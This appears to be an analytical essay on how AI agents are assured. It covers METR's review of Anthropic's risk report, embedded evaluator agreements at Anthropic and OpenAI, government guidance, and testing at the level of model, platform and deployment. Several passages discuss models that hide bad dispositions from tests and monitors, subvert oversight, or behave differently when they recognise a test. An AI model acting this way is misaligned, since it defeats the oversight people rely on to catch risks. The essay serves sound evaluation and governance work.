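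Anthropic's August report argued that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards.

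They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that METR later received. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

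Anthropic's method helps explain why it matters what makes the risk low. In April it divided the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Training is meant to lower the first, while monitoring and security are meant to lower the second.

Low estimates are reassuring only if someone has measured both chances well, and limited capability makes both look better. Anthropic first claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to act without detection. Tests will tend to reveal bad dispositions in a model that hides things badly, and monitors will tend to catch it, but a model that hides things well could get past both. The two layers would then weaken together, so the company could not count on one to make up for the other.

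That change may not be far off. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In April, Anthropic had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged them tolerable at its models' level of capability at the time, but not for much more capable models.

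"Low catastrophic risk" is therefore not a reason for customers to widen an agent's permissions. METR's conclusion gives little support to relying on training alone or on monitoring alone. It covers Anthropic's internal monitoring, not the auto mode that customers use, and models that existed by July 15, before Claude Opus 5 came out. It does not cover everyday losses such as a deleted database.

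METR had reached a similar verdict earlier, when it reviewed the February risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed with the report's conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but found problems with the evidence. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests supported the conclusion.

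### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Both labs promised evaluators more access after the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

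OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
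|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
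| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |

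The agreement with Anthropic is broader, and Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot silence the evaluators. Redactions can still leave readers with little evidence to judge. METR reported its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

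Critics of OpenAI's programme object mostly to its scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

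In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

Transluce did obtain some useful protections. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will publish which access requests OpenAI declined and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can report the refusal.

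This work does not cover customers' deployments. OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also dealt with agents used inside those companies. The consultancy Accenture comes closest to an exception, because it will draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI when it tests Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a financial interest in their confidence in the technology.

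This focus makes sense for catastrophic risk, because a lab's internal agents may have more powerful models and more access than any customer's agents do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But a customer benefits only indirectly, if the evaluators find a bad disposition before the model ships.

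Some people doubt that these evaluators are independent at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to lab employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR itself discloses the ties. Its willingness to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate suggests that the ties have not made it uncritical, but it cannot make Anthropic act on the criticism. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority.

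### What official guidance asks each party to test

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addresses deployers most directly. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary and applies to organisations that build their own agents or buy them. It asks them to limit an agent's access before deployment and to test whether it completes whole tasks, follows policies and uses tools correctly. It recommends realistic test environments, a gradual launch and continued monitoring. Trying an agent on the wholesaler's 100 invoices would be a small version of this testing.

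In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked developers, deployers and researchers how to measure the security of agents and how to restrict and monitor their access once deployed. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and research on agents' security and identity. Neither announcement specified who should run which tests, so American deployers could not use them as a checklist.

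The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is aimed at model developers. Signatories, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill that pledge. The platform provider gets less attention than deployers, who have duties in Singapore, or developers, who are covered by the accord, even though it decides when the model changes and which controls are on by default.

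### Should assurance cover the model, the system or each deployment?

Testing the model is efficient because one developer's work can protect every customer. Only the developer can show evaluators the training process or pay for enough runs to find rare faults. Testing is still expensive. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic also says nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should see and report.

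Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors need definite claims to check, but AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. If she is right, giving evaluators more access will produce better-informed opinions before it produces anything like a financial audit. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

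Many failures involve more than one part of a system, which is the case for testing the parts together. Lu and Bengio sort the failures behind the 2026 incidents by whether they lay mainly in the model, mainly in the surrounding system, or in both. They put uncontrolled coordination between agents and failure to stop in the last group. They therefore treat the boundary of assurance as relative, with a tested model becoming one part of an agent and the tested agent becoming one part of a company's larger system. They propose an architecture but do not report tests of it, and one component, a supervisory model called Scientist AI, is Bengio's own project.

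Their approach requires someone to repeat the checks at each level. A platform with four models and ten controls that customers can turn on or off has 4 × 2¹⁰, or 4,096, configurations before anyone connects a tool, and a provider cannot test them all. It could test the default configuration with each model, publish the results, and repeat the tests before switching models. The results would cover the many customers who never change the defaults and give the others a baseline for comparison. Most products in the AI Agent Index had no published internal safety results at the end of 2025, so even this would be a considerable change.

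Only a test of the wholesaler's own deployment can find its problem, because the fault depends on the agent's permission to edit purchase orders. If a clerk needs three minutes to check each of the 100 results, one round of testing takes five hours, and repeating it after monthly updates would take 60 hours a year. That is probably worthwhile for a business with 400 mismatched invoices a month, but unrealistic for a sole trader who pays $20 a month for a personal agent. Such users depend almost entirely on the tests that the developer and platform provider have run.

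Deployment tests can also do harm. The labs' own evaluations reached outside companies in 2026, even though the labs had far more expertise than most customers. A deployer should test on a copy of its systems with the same permissions, invented records and no route to real bank accounts, and should confirm that the copy is isolated before testing. The copy will never match the live system exactly, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently, so a cautious deployer would then let the agent handle a few real invoices with a clerk approving each one.

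No single customer sees enough failures to know what to test for. Lu and Bengio want organisations and countries to record evidence in common formats, so that trusted bodies can combine it without exposing confidential details. Companies may be reluctant to take part, since a record of near misses could embarrass them or help someone who sues them. A platform provider could start smaller by collecting anonymised test cases from willing customers and running all of them before each model update. A test based on the wholesaler's mismatched invoices would then also protect customers who had never thought to check for that problem.
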